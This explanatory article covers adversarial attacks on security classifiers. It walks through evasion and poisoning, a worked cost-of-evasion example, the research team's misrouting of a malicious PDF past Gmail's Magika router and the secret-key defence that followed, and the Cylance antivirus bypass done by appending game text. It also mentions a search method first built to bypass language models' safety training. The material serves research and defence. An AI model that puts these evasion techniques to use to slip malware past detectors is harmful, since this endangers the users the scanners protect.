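# Machine-learning classifiers that make security decisions: which deployed uses can be manipulated

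## Kantchelian's statement and how a classifier is deceived

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to a class, such as malicious or harmless, using a rule derived from labelled examples. Mail services run classifiers on attachments, antivirus products on program files, banks on card payments, and identity services on photographs of faces. These classifiers make security-critical decisions, meaning decisions to block, admit, pay or flag where somebody profits from a mistake. That person has good reason to find out how the classifier responds and to give it misleading input. Adversarial machine learning is the study of this manipulation and the defences against it.

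In 2016 Alex Kantchelian, who worked in this field at the University of California, Berkeley, said in Popular Science's *Fooling the machine* that every system which relies on machine learning for security-critical decisions is "potentially vulnerable" to a certain kind of attack. He meant attacks with adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has deliberately altered to make a classifier misjudge them without changing what they really are. Most of the article dealt with pictures and sound. Researchers had added faint distortions to a photograph of a school bus, and a neural network (a classifier built from layers of simple adjustable units) then labelled it an ostrich. Two other groups had produced bursts of noise that voice assistants carried out as spoken commands. Kantchelian extended the finding to systems used for security.

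By saying "potentially", Kantchelian claimed only that any such classifier may have inputs that it gets wrong. That leaves open whether anyone can find those inputs with reasonable effort, and whether a criminal would bother when there is an easier way in. Allison Bishop, a security researcher at Columbia University, raised the second doubt in the same article. Some researchers had suggested that an attacker could bypass a driverless car's camera and inject altered images into its vision system. Bishop replied that anyone with that kind of access could simply send a picture of a stop sign, without the subtle distortions.

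Kantchelian also commented in the article on adversarial training, a defense in which a classifier learns from altered inputs with their correct labels so that it resists them later. Ian Goodfellow, then at Google, had trained image networks on both doctored and natural pictures. This reduced the attack's effectiveness by more than 90 percent and improved the networks' performance on their original task. The audio groups reported a similar reduction. Kantchelian said that attackers are always ahead in computer security, and that it would be "a little dangerous to say we solved all the problems" by retraining.

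Later research supported his view. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes many defences that withstood weak attacks but failed against stronger ones. One team bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and another circumvented 13 published defences. The taxonomy still counts three approaches as resilient: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. Adversarial training usually loses some accuracy on ordinary inputs. The other two provide mathematical guarantees, but randomised smoothing, which takes the most likely verdict over many noisy copies of an input, does so for only some inputs, and formal verification scales badly to large networks.

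### From score to decision

Before a classifier processes a message or a payment, other software turns it into a list of numbers called features. For an email, these might be the number of links, the age of the sender's domain and the frequency of certain words. The classifier combines the features into one number, the score. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A tree ensemble, common in fraud detection, consists of many decision trees. Each tree applies a short series of yes-or-no tests to single features and outputs a number, and the ensemble adds these numbers together. A neural network passes the features through successive layers of weighted sums. Training automatically adjusts these weights or trees until the malicious examples mostly score higher than the harmless ones.

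This procedure tests whether a file's features add up to a high number, not whether the file is malicious. A high number indicates a malicious file only as long as new inputs resemble the training examples. Doug Tygar, a Berkeley professor who worked with Kantchelian, told Popular Science that the algorithms can handle random noise but were not designed for data chosen by an adversary.

The last step is the decision threshold, the score above which the system acts. Lowering it catches more attacks but also produces more false positives, which are harmless inputs treated as malicious. Security systems have to keep the false-positive rate very low because harmless inputs vastly outnumber malicious ones. Suppose a mail service scans a million attachments a day and a thousand of them are malicious. At a low threshold, the scanner might catch 99 percent of the malicious files and wrongly block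 1 percent of the harmless ones. It would then block 990 malicious files and 9,990 harmless ones, so about ten out of every eleven blocked files would be harmless. At a higher threshold, it might catch 90 percent of the malicious files and wrongly block one harmless file in ten thousand, or about 100 a day. Most operators would choose the higher threshold, even though it would let through 100 malicious files a day.

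So an attacker only has to get a malicious file below the threshold, which the operator has already raised for the sake of ordinary customers, even if the file still looks somewhat suspicious. Similarly, Vassilev and colleagues write that detectors of unusual behaviour in computer systems need very low rates of both false alarms and missed detections, and that trying to achieve both leaves the models more open to attack.

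### When the attacker strikes, and with what knowledge

NIST's taxonomy separates attacks by the stage at which they happen. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input to a trained classifier until the classifier gets it wrong. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data so that the classifier learns the wrong rule. Vassilev and colleagues trace evasion of linear spam filters to 2004. They date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a program that generated signatures for computer worms.

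Evasion requires control over one's own input, which anyone who sends mail or holds a stolen card already has, and it affects that input and others like it. Poisoning requires a way to influence the training data, and it affects everyone who relies on the classifier. Some attackers poison the data to degrade the classifier until its owner switches it off. Others want it to misjudge a few chosen inputs, or they plant a backdoor, a pattern that makes the classifier misjudge any input containing it.

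Security products are unusually open to poisoning because they have to keep learning from material that strangers submit. For instance, anyone can send files to the threat-intelligence platforms that supply examples of malware. Antivirus signatures or other outside methods then provide the labels, so the attacker controls the examples but not their labels. NIST calls poisoning under this constraint clean-label poisoning, and it is harder to carry out than poisoning with false labels.

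How an attacker can evade a classifier depends mostly on what they know about it. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its internal parameters. They can therefore compute the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input shifts the score fastest, and follow it until the score crosses the threshold. Few criminals have this much knowledge, and researchers study white-box attacks mainly to learn how a system would fare against the strongest possible attacker.

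In a black-box attack, the attacker has no such knowledge and can at most submit inputs and look at the answers. If the system returns scores, the attacker can see whether each alteration helped and estimate the gradient from the differences. If it returns only a verdict, the attacker can still find the boundary between "blocked" and "passed" by trial and error, but this takes longer. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent techniques typically need fewer than a thousand queries. A cloud service that sells predictions will answer that many for a little money, but a bank that freezes a card after a few refusals will not. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the type of model or the features it uses, but does not know the parameters.

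A transfer attack avoids most of the queries to the target. The attacker trains a surrogate model to imitate the target, uses full white-box knowledge of the surrogate to create an adversarial example, and then tries that example on the real system. This often succeeds because models that learn the same task tend to draw similar boundaries. The black-box experiment that prompted much of the Popular Science article was a transfer attack. Researchers from Pennsylvania State University, Google and the US Army Research Laboratory attacked an image classifier hosted on MetaMind, an online service for developers, without using anything they knew about its design. The classifier mislabeled up to 84.24 percent of their altered images. However, the researchers had trained the target network themselves, so nobody was defending it.

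These definitions follow the March 2025 edition of the taxonomy, the latest final one. On 9 November 2026 NIST put out the draft of a successor, Hamin's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), written with Vassilev, Oprea and two others, and it accepts comments until 18 December. In its announcement NIST (2026) gave the draft's focus as attacks on agentic systems, in which a language model takes actions on its own. (The draft speaks of "SI", for super intelligence, where earlier editions had "AI", in line with an executive order mentioned in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.)

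### The cheapest change that works

How vulnerable a given classifier is can be stated exactly. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, took over an existing definition and called it the optimal evasion problem. Let x be the original input, x′ an altered version, c the classifier's verdict and d some measure of the distance between two inputs. The attacker's task is then to

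minimise d(x, x′) subject to c(x) ≠ c(x′).

The problem is to find the smallest change to an input that flips the classifier's verdict. The larger that change has to be, the more robust the classifier. The answer depends on how the size of a change is measured, and the paper uses four measures, which are easiest to see in an example.

Take an invented mail filter with three features, each on a scale from 0 to 10: how suspicious the linked web address looks (a), how much pressure the wording puts on the reader (b), and how long the sender has corresponded with the recipient (c). The filter computes

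score = 6a + 3b − 2c

and blocks any message that scores above 40. A fraudulent message with a = 5, b = 6 and c = 1 scores 30 + 18 − 2 = 46, so the filter blocks it. To get through, the attacker has to lose 6 points.

| Distance | What it measures | Smallest change that gets the message through |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | How many features differ | One feature: a down by 1, or b down by 2, or c up by 3 |
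| L1 | The sum of all the changes | a down by 1, for a total of 1 |
| L2 | The square root of the sum of the squared changes | a down by about 0.73, b down by 0.37, c up by 0.24, for a length of 0.86 |
| L∞ | The largest single change | All three features move by about 0.55 |

Minimising L0 tends to produce a few alterations of any size, while minimising L∞ tends to produce tiny alterations everywhere. L1 and L2 lie in between. A photograph with a faint pattern over every pixel is close to the original by L∞ but very far from it by L0. The relevant measure depends on what the attacker can do. For example, L0 suits a spammer who adds one paragraph to a message.

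None of the four is measured in dollars, but d can be. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that the distance can stand for the price an attacker pays to change the input, and their method accepts a different price for each feature. Suppose the fraudster pays $30 per point of a for a web address with a better reputation, $2 per point of b for softer wording, and $15 per point of c for a history of harmless correspondence. Lowering a by 1 then costs $30, raising c by 3 costs $45, and lowering b by 2 costs $4. Rewriting the text is the cheapest way past the filter, even though the web address has twice the wording's weight in the score.

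An altered input must still do its job, which we can call the working constraint. Here, the message must still frighten someone into paying. If the wording stops persuading anyone once b drops below 5, the fraudster can lower b by only one point, which costs $2 and takes 3 points off the score. The cheapest way to remove the remaining 3 points is to lower a by half a point for $15, so the total cost rises from $4 to $17. If the operator also lowers the threshold from 40 to 34, the fraudster has to take 12 points off the score in total, which costs at least $47. As before, lowering the threshold produces more false positives. The $47 may also matter little to the fraudster if the same changes work for ten thousand messages.

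Constraints in practice are far stricter than this one. A program file has to run, network traffic has to arrive, and features often depend on one another in ways that rule out most combinations. Vassilev and colleagues cite two groups who found that methods from image research, when applied unchanged to security data, produce inputs that cannot exist. After finding the right feature values, an attacker must still build a file or message that has them.

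### Trees and networks on handwritten digits

By 2016, researchers had studied evasion mostly on models whose scores change smoothly, especially neural networks. An attacker can fool these models by following the gradient of the score. A tree ensemble gives the attacker no gradient to follow, because each test in a tree compares one feature with a fixed threshold. The score stays flat until a feature crosses a threshold, and then it jumps. This gave researchers reason to hope that trees would be harder to fool.

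Kantchelian and colleagues proved that finding any input on the other side of a tree ensemble's threshold is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their proof turns 3-SAT, a standard hard logic problem, into a tree ensemble. The ensembles that ordinary training produces turned out to be much easier to search. Because the score changes only at fixed points, there is a finite set of combinations to search, and the researchers wrote the search as a mixed integer linear program, a type of optimisation problem for which good solvers exist. The program has a yes-or-no variable for each question in the trees and another variable for each end point of a tree. Its constraints keep the answers consistent, select exactly one end point per tree, and require the total score to cross the threshold. The solver then returns the smallest change that flips the verdict.

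For the comparison they used images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each, and the task of telling a "2" from a "6". They trained seven classifiers on 11,876 images:

- two linear models, which differed in how training restrained their weights
- an ensemble of 1,000 boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones
- a random forest of 80 trees
- a neural network with three hidden layers
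- a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, which in effect judges an input by its similarity to stored examples
- a model that combines many linear classifiers and takes the largest output

The linear models misclassified 1.5 percent of the test images, and the other five models misclassified between 0.20 and 0.25 percent. Trees and networks were therefore about equally accurate. The researchers then took a hundred images that all seven models had classified correctly and looked for the smallest change to each image that would make each model misclassify it.

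The two tree ensembles were the easiest to evade on all four distance measures, and the changes that fooled them were negligible when measured by L1 or L2. The support vector machine appeared the hardest to evade, while the neural network and the combination of linear classifiers did about as well as each other. One of the two linear models was clearly more brittle because its training had concentrated large weights on a few pixels, so a small change to those pixels changed its score a lot.

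Part of this ranking is less certain because the solver could find the true minimum only for the trees and the linear models. For the neural network and the support vector machine, the researchers used searches that return a good answer but not necessarily the best one, so those two models may be easier to fool than they appeared. The exact comparisons still hold, including the one between the random forest and the combination of linear classifiers, which had the same error rate but was much harder to fool.

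In the second half of the paper, the researchers tried to make the boosted trees harder to deceive, using a form of adversarial training they called adversarial boosting. Before adding each new tree, they altered up to 28 of the 784 pixels in every training image, choosing the changes that hurt the current ensemble most, and added the altered images to the training set with their correct labels. An exact search for these changes would have been far too slow, so they devised a fast approximate search that changes one pixel at a time, choosing the most damaging change at each step. After 1,000 rounds, the ensemble had been trained on more than 11 million altered images. Its test error fell slightly, from 0.25 to 0.20 percent, and it became more robust than the support vector machine by L0, the measure used in its training. By L1, L2 and L∞, it became markedly less robust than the original ensemble.

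That result illustrates Kantchelian's doubts about retraining. The hardened trees resisted the kind of alteration they had been trained on but did worse against other kinds, and an attacker can choose which kind to use.

The benchmark also shows that tree models share this weakness with neural networks, which matters because many fraud systems use trees. But it is a laboratory result about digits. Pixels can change independently of one another, the attacker knew everything about the model, and nothing beyond the picture itself constrained the attack. A test on "2" and "6" also cannot show how trees and networks compare on card payments. Kantchelian and colleagues left practical security systems to later work.

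### Where classifiers make such decisions

The table lists the main deployed uses in networks and mail, fraud detection and access control.

| Use | Who decides | What, and about whom | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Networks and mail** | | | |
| Attachment scanning | Mail service | Whether a sender's file reaches the recipient | Delivery of a malicious document |
| Spam filtering | Mail service | Whether a sender's message lands in the inbox | Readers for an advertisement or a fraud |
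| Phishing-page detection | Browser maker or security firm | Whether to warn visitors about a website | Passwords and card numbers |
| Antivirus | Security product on the user's computer | Whether a program may run | Control of the computer |
| File analysis by language model | Security team or its supplier | Whether a suspicious file is dangerous | A verdict of "harmless" |
| Intrusion detection | Network operator | Whether a machine's traffic raises an alarm | Time inside the network unnoticed |
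| **Fraud detection** | | | |
| Payment scoring | Bank or payment processor | Whether a cardholder's payment goes through | Goods or money at someone else's expense |
| **Access control** | | | |
| Face verification | Bank, public agency or contractor | Whether an applicant is the person on the document | An account or benefit in another name |
| Voice verification | Bank's telephone service | Whether a caller is the customer | Access to the customer's account |
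| Detection of automated visitors | Website operator | Whether a visitor is a person or a program | Mass sign-ups, ticket hoarding, password guessing |

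## Gmail's attachment scanner

Gmail scans more than 300 billion attachments for malware every week, according to Elie Bursztein's talk *How AI helps keeping Gmail inboxes malware free*. Kantchelian's experiments on handwritten digits could not show whether a working system of this size has the weakness he described. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), Nasr, Fratantonio and eight colleagues, all working at Google or Google DeepMind, tested Gmail's scanner with the Gmail team's permission. They got a malicious file through by making a small neural network misidentify its file type, and then helped Gmail's engineers install a defence.

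### Three stages

Running every scanner on every attachment would take too much computing, so Gmail narrows the work in three stages. First, a fast signature check compares the file with patterns from known malware. If nothing matches, the second stage determines the file's type and routes it to a scanner built for that type, such as one for PDFs or Windows programs. Several tools share the routing, including a neural network called Magika, older programs that apply handwritten rules, and checks on the file extension (such as .pdf). In the third stage, the chosen scanner examines the file in depth.

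These scanners depend on the structure of the file format they scan. Gmail's scanner for Office documents, for example, takes the document apart, extracts any macros (small programs inside a document) and feeds their features to a classifier. Bursztein reported that, of the malicious Office documents Gmail detected in 2021, 36 percent were caught only by this scanner, about 12 percent only by other scanners, and the remaining 52 percent by both. If all those documents had evaded the Office scanner, more than a third of them would probably have reached an inbox.

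If a malicious PDF goes to the scanner for Windows programs, that scanner looks for code where a Windows program keeps it, finds none, and doesn't flag the file. The PDF scanner might well have caught the file but never receives it. The attacker therefore only has to make a PDF look like another type of file, rather than get it past a classifier trained to recognise malicious PDFs.

Attacks on routing predate neural routers. In 2012, Jana and Shmatikov tested 36 antivirus scanners with simple, well-known viruses (*Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit*). They changed the data describing each file's type and structure but not the malicious code. Each scanner missed some of the altered files. Three of the tricks also got past Gmail's scanner at the time, even though the researchers knew nothing about it.

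Criminals do this too, with files that are valid in two formats at once. *Where the Polyglots Are* (Koch, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) reports 15 real attack chains that relied on such files, including one that spread the banking trojan IcedID and one connected to the North Korean group Lazarus. It also cites a test in which four commercial security products missed all 199 malicious files that combined a picture with a Java program. Koch and colleagues suspect, but couldn't prove, that the products identified the files as pictures and never analysed the program. None of these attacks needed a gradient, which fits the argument that real attackers seldom compute one.

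### What Magika looks at

Google built Magika because handwritten rules for identifying file types break easily. One widely used tool recognised a line of JavaScript only when there were no spaces around the equals sign. In *Magika*, Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (2024) instead trained a neural network on 24 million files of 113 types. Its average F1 score, which penalises both missed files and wrong labels, was 99 percent. The best older tool scored 88 percent, counting only the types it supported. Google reported in its public release announcement, *Magika* (2024), that the improved accuracy let it scan 11 percent more files with its specialised document scanners. Magika had therefore considerably reduced accidental misrouting before anyone tried to misroute files deliberately.

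The version of Magika that Gmail used reads only the 512 bytes at the beginning, middle and end of each file, 1,536 in total, so that it can reach a verdict in a few milliseconds. An attacker who changes only three of those bytes in a three-megabyte file alters a millionth of the file but about 0.2 percent of the network's input. Nasr and colleagues put their alterations at 0.1 to 1 percent of the input, which is in line with other adversarial attacks.

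The network outputs a probability for each file type, and Magika accepts a type only if its probability exceeds the threshold that the developers set for it. If no type meets its threshold, Magika returns a generic label, either plain text or unknown. An attacker can therefore remove the correct label by pushing the true type's probability below its threshold, without making the file pass as another type.

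Magika was trained mostly on files whose makers had no reason to disguise them. Many of the samples came from VirusTotal, a service that runs submitted files through dozens of antivirus products. Fratantonio and colleagues used only those that no product had flagged, because malware often hides its type and wrongly labelled examples would have harmed the training. Slides from the security conference hack.lu (2025) describe real malware from 2020 that joins a legitimate installer to a malicious Java program. Magika sometimes identifies such files as Java and sometimes as installers.

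Fratantonio and colleagues warned that attackers might use Magika's published network to find small changes to a file that mislead it, and that making the network resist such changes would take significant work. Google nevertheless added Magika to Gmail's existing routers because it was more accurate on many important file types. Gmail then relied on Magika for those types, although the network was not designed to withstand attack.

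### Thirteen bytes

Nasr and colleagues suspected that Gmail ran the version of Magika that Google had published. They sent several samples through Gmail, and the results matched those from the public version. The two models had identical parameters, so anyone could download the parameters needed for a white-box attack.

The researchers adapted a search method that two of them, Nasr and Nicholas Carlini, had helped develop to bypass language models' safety training. The method uses the gradient to find the bytes that most influence the classification, tries replacements, keeps the most damaging one and repeats. They measured each attack by the number of bytes it changed, which is the L0 distance used in Kantchelian's paper.

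In the first test, the researchers took ten files of each of the 113 types, 1,130 in all, and let the search change any byte that Magika reads, even if the file would no longer open. Changing fewer than three bytes was enough to make Magika assign a wrong type to more than half of the binary files (those that aren't readable text). Changing five bytes did so for 90 percent of the files, and changing ten did so for nearly all of them. The test measures how easily the router fails, but because the files came from Magika's own test set, it doesn't show whether any malware would get through.

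The second test required the altered file to remain valid. The recipient's computer must still recognize a PDF as a PDF, for example, and the file's internal structure must stay intact. Most formats have parts that do not affect how the file works, such as comments and descriptive names, and the researchers changed only those. They tested seven formats common in malware campaigns: PDF, ZIP archives, Word and Excel files, Linux programs, PNG images and JavaScript. With up to 13 changed bytes, the attack succeeded for 90 percent of files in every format, and with no limit on changed bytes it always succeeded. Word and Excel files needed the most changes.

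Requiring the file to keep working raised the number of bytes an attacker must change from 5 to 13. This modest increase shows that common file formats give an attacker many ways to alter a file without breaking it. However, the researchers confirmed only that the samples in their demonstration were still harmful, and did not check every format.

The number of changed bytes is also a weaker measure here than the number of changed pixels is in image research. A photograph with too many altered pixels looks wrong to a person, but nobody inspects the bytes of an attachment, and a malicious file with a thousand changed bytes is just as malicious. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this but use the count to compare defences, and because success with so few bytes shows how fragile the network was.

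### One file through Gmail

To test whether misrouting defeats the whole pipeline, the researchers sent a real malicious PDF between two of their own accounts, and Gmail delivered it. They had obtained permission in advance, and no other user received the file.

This was a proof of concept with one sample, and it required more than making Magika misidentify the file. The researchers chose a PDF that popular antivirus products already failed to detect, so that the signature check would not stop it. They also had to make the older type detectors that work alongside Magika misidentify it. The test file had to arrive without its usual extension, because Gmail apparently sends any file whose name ends in .pdf to the PDF scanner, whatever type Magika assigns, and Gmail blocks any file with the extension of a Windows program.

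That makes the attack less useful to a criminal, because many computers use the extension to choose which program opens a file. The researchers' PDF opened normally on Ubuntu, a version of Linux that few office workers use. On other systems, the attacker might have to persuade the victim to rename the file first, which would make some victims suspicious. The demonstration proves that there was a way to get malware through Gmail, but Nasr and colleagues don't estimate how often it would have worked, and they report no criminal who used it.

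### Five defences that fell short

The researchers wanted the repair to stop the router, Magika, from being the weakest part of the pipeline, not to make it immune to attack. Gmail would keep its own version of the model private, so an attacker would have to work with surrogate models. For their tests, the researchers assumed that the attacker knows the published design and training method, has gathered millions of similar files and can train many models, but lacks Gmail's parameters.

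The simplest idea was to train Magika again. Training involves randomness, so a second run gives different parameters even with the same design. With 10 changed bytes, attacks built on one such model worked on another only 35 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent when the attacker had the target itself. But an attacker can train several models and look for changes that fool all of them. Such changes tend to exploit what the models have in common, which the target is likely to share. As the number of models grew, the attack became nearly as effective as one built on the target itself.

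An attacker with a single surrogate succeeded even less often when the private model had a different architecture, with other layer sizes and depths. Training a varied collection of surrogates again recovered much of the lost success rate, but did not guarantee success against a defender with a lot of computing power.

The researchers then changed which parts of the file the private model reads, shifting each of the three segments by up to a few hundred bytes. An attacker who doesn't know the shifts may alter bytes that the model never reads. The change made a single surrogate far less useful, but the number of plausible shifts is limited. With up to 4,096 surrogates trained on different shifts, the attack succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. An attacker who first sent test files to narrow down the shifts needed less computation.

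All three changes leave accuracy on ordinary files about the same, but adversarial training lowers it. Nasr and colleagues trained a private model on files with up to 5, 10 or 15 altered bytes. The model resisted attacks within the limit it had trained on, but nearly every attack that changed more bytes succeeded. Accuracy on unaltered files fell from 99 percent without adversarial training to 97 percent with the 10-byte limit and below 90 percent with the 15-byte limit.

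If the two-percentage-point loss of accuracy carried over to 300 billion attachments a week, Gmail would misidentify another six billion files weekly. The real number would differ because the test set, unlike Gmail's traffic, contains equal numbers of each file type. Some of the misidentified files would be malicious, and they would go to the wrong scanner without any effort by their senders. Kantchelian's hardened trees lost no accuracy on ordinary digits, so the loss evidently depends on the task. For Gmail it was too large, especially since an attacker could apply the same training to the surrogates.

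The fifth attempt used similarity unpairing, a technique described in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2022). The developer trains the public model a little further so that its gradients point in different directions from the private model's. A change that fools the public model is then less likely to fool the private one. The public Magika stayed accurate, and attacks developed on it worked less often against the private model until the attacker produced more unpaired models and attacked them all together.

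### The secret key

Gmail's defence scrambles the network's input. It splits the 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks of 16 and passes each block through one round of AES, a standard encryption method, using a secret key. The private network learns to recognise file types by training on the scrambled files. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

AES normally applies at least ten rounds, after which changing one bit of a block changes the entire output unpredictably. A network could learn almost nothing general from such data, and accuracy fell significantly as Nasr and colleagues added rounds. But a single round of standard AES spreads a changed byte over only part of its block, which leaves enough of the pattern for the network to learn from.

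The key hinders transfer because a surrogate is useful only if it responds to changes in the same way as the target. An attacker can copy the design and collect similar files, but has to train the surrogate with a different key. The same altered byte then reaches the two networks as different numbers, and each network was trained on its own version. A change that pushes the surrogate towards "picture" will therefore push the target in a largely unrelated direction. Training more surrogates helps little, because an AES key has at least 128 bits, and no attacker can cover that many possible keys as they could cover the shifts.

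Researchers had tried the same principle on images. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) scrambled images with a key and tested the method against attackers who trained a substitute model with their own key. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted models for Enhancing Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2024) describes how using different keys can reduce the transfer of adversarial examples, even between models with the same architecture.

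Someone who has both the private model and its key can change a byte, scramble the result, look at the score and try again, just as with the original Magika. The method hides the boundary between file types but doesn't move it further from ordinary files, so the key also gives limited protection against an attacker who sends Gmail a very large number of test files and observes which ones arrive. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge both attacks.

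In a test of the defence, the attacker had 512 surrogates, each with its own key, and looked for changes that fooled all of them. With 50 changed bytes, the attack succeeded 20 percent of the time. Some of those successes may not be due to transfer from the surrogates, since changing many bytes at random also makes the network fail occasionally.

### What a higher cost is worth

Nasr and colleagues argue that this is the right standard for a deployed system. More than a decade of research has failed to eliminate adversarial examples, so a defender who waits for immunity will wait indefinitely. If the router is harder to fool than the rest of the pipeline, attackers no longer have a reason to target it. The researchers compare the key with other small secrets in computer security, such as the random placement of programs in memory, which also stops an attacker from preparing everything in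 advance.

The computing an attacker needs is a better measure of how much harder the attack became than the number of bytes to change, because the researchers found that most common binary formats leave room for more than a thousand harmless changes near the start of the file. Training the original Magika took just under a week on one consumer graphics card. If each surrogate took as long, training 512 of them on that card would take almost ten years. A criminal group could rent hundreds of cards and finish in a week or two, but it would have to pay for them and would still fail four times out of five. Malware kits advertised as able to evade antivirus products cost between $400 and $5,000 when Bursztein gave his talk, so attackers have cheaper ways to try to avoid detection.

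A success rate of 20 percent would still be enough for an attacker who sends thousands of differently altered files, provided that the other layers let them through. The people who designed the defence also measured that rate, and the NIST taxonomy lists other defences that failed against stronger attacks, so an outside test would be valuable. Even so, Nasr and colleagues report a defence that was deployed in the system where the attack had worked, which is rare in this literature.

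### Publishing a model that guards a service

Gmail was exposed because Google both published Magika and ran the identical copy in production. Publishing a model that is merely similar to the production one also carries some risk. Hong and colleagues studied 19 pairs of image classifiers, each with a large private model and a smaller public version for phones and similar devices. Access to the public version let an attacker fool the private one with 10 to 100 times fewer queries. It would be safest to build the public model separately, with different data and a different design. Hong and colleagues consider that impractical because the company would have to maintain everything twice and the public model would be less accurate.

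Keeping Magika private would not have been enough to protect the scanner. In 2012, Jana and Shmatikov defeated scanners, most of them closed-source, and concluded that "secrecy of the file-processing logic is a weak defense". An outsider can learn a program's logic by feeding it files. A random key is easier to protect than a whole design, and the owner can replace it if it leaks, though here that would mean retraining the network.

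Publication also has clear benefits. Magika had more than a million downloads a month when Google published *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025), which introduced a version that recognises over 200 file types. Competitors can also measure their own tools against it. In *Fast And Accurate Text Content File Type Identification* (2026), Nandan, Brautbar and Raff at the security company CrowdStrike found that their network was about four times faster than Magika and more accurate on text files. Nasr and colleagues add that open models let security researchers study realistic systems. Their own paper is weak evidence for that, because seven of the ten researchers had also helped to build Magika, and Google could have given them the parameters without publishing anything.

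The key protects only Gmail's copy of Magika. An organisation that puts the public version in front of its own scanners is as exposed as Gmail was before the repair, because attackers can download the same router. The newer public model reads different parts of a file (1,024 bytes from each end, according to the documentation of an independent version on the package site Hex), but attackers can look that up too. Nasr and colleagues released the code for their defence and withheld the code for the attack. To use the defence, an organisation would have to choose a key and train its own network on millions of files, which it would have to collect itself because Google did not release the training data.

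## Antivirus on the user's computer

A malicious attachment that gets through Gmail does harm only if someone opens it, and an antivirus product on that person's computer usually inspects it first. In July 2019, two researchers in Sydney showed that CylancePROTECT, a well-known product whose maker had built its business on a learned classifier, accepted most malicious programs after the researchers added text from a computer game to them.

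### What the product examines

A Windows program is a file in a standard format, with headers that describe the program and sections that hold its code and data. A static detector reads this file without running it. It records features such as the file's size, the date in its header, the text it contains and how random its bytes look. It also lists the functions that the program imports from Windows. Programs rely on Windows to open files or use the network, so the imports give a good idea of what a program can do. Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues point out in *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) that a program that imports functions for encrypting files looks very different from a text editor. A classifier that scores these features can recognise malware that nobody has seen before.

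Most products combine the classifier with other checks. Vendors keep the details secret, but *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a typical arrangement from what vendors have published. The product first checks the file against two lists, which takes hundredths of a second. It blocks any file that matches a malware signature on the blocklist. The allowlist contains digital fingerprints of programs known to be harmless, which prevents false positives on, for example, parts of Windows.

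The static classifier scores files that match neither list, which takes a fraction of a second. If the score is inconclusive, the product may run the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and pass a record of its behaviour to another classifier. This takes several seconds, and some malware detects the sandbox and does nothing harmful until the test ends. Products may also monitor programs on the computer itself. CylancePROTECT, for instance, included memory protection and script controls.

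An attacker who fools an antivirus product's learned model may still fail to infect the computer, because the product has other layers of defense. How much these layers help varies by product.

### Cylance and the computer game

Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the security firm Skylight Cyber bought the product and reverse-engineered its software. According to the firm's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), the software converted each program into 7,000 features, and a neural network calculated a single score from them. Scores ranged from −1,000 for the most malicious files to 1,000 for the most harmless. Unlike in the earlier examples, a high score meant that a file was judged harmless.

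A second mechanism compared each program with a few dozen stored profiles and overruled the network when the match was close. The researchers suspected that Cylance had added it to correct mistakes, such as false positives on legitimate programs. Imitating a profile looked too difficult because the comparison used thousands of features, some of them hard to change. But one profile had the name of a popular online game, and the researchers guessed that Cylance had also retrained the network to accept that game.

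If so, the network might treat the game's text as evidence that a program was harmless. The researchers copied this text into a version of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, without changing its code. Mimikatz's score rose from −852 to 999.

They then did the same to the ten most common malicious programs of May 2019, and all ten passed as harmless. Of 384 other malicious files from online collections, about 84 percent passed, according to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), and the average score rose from −920 to 630. Adding the text several times raised the share that passed to 88.54 percent, or 340 files.

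The researchers also ran altered programs on virtual machines with CylancePROTECT installed, and the product did not stop the programs. This is stronger evidence than a test of the model alone, because the product's other defenses could also have blocked them. Ryan Permeh, Cylance's founder and chief scientist, told Vice that the product also used signatures and handwritten rules, but that the learned model took precedence.

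Like the Gmail researchers, Ashkenazy and Zini had the target's own model to experiment on. Cylance had encrypted the model, but its product had to be able to use it on every customer's computer, so Ashkenazy and Zini could use it too. Gmail's defence depends on a key that never leaves Google's servers, but a classifier that runs on customers' computers can't be hidden this way because attackers can be customers too.

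### The fix and what remains disputed

Skylight Cyber published its findings on 18 July 2019 without first warning BlackBerry Cylance. BlackBerry Cylance (2019) initially confirmed that the flaw could bypass "the anti-malware component" of its product. On 21 July it wrote instead that the technique bypassed one of several anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. By then it had corrected the scoring on its own servers, and it promised an update for customers' computers within days.

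In its fix, Cylance added checks to the software that extracts the features, to detect manipulation and keep it from affecting the score. It also changed the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

Skylight Cyber called the attack a universal bypass, but Cylance rejected that term. CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, gives a success rate of about 85 percent from the researchers and 50 percent from Cylance's internal tests. Neither rate makes the bypass strictly universal, but even at 50 percent, an attacker with two or three malicious programs would probably get one through. CERT/CC concluded that the attack would take little effort at either rate.

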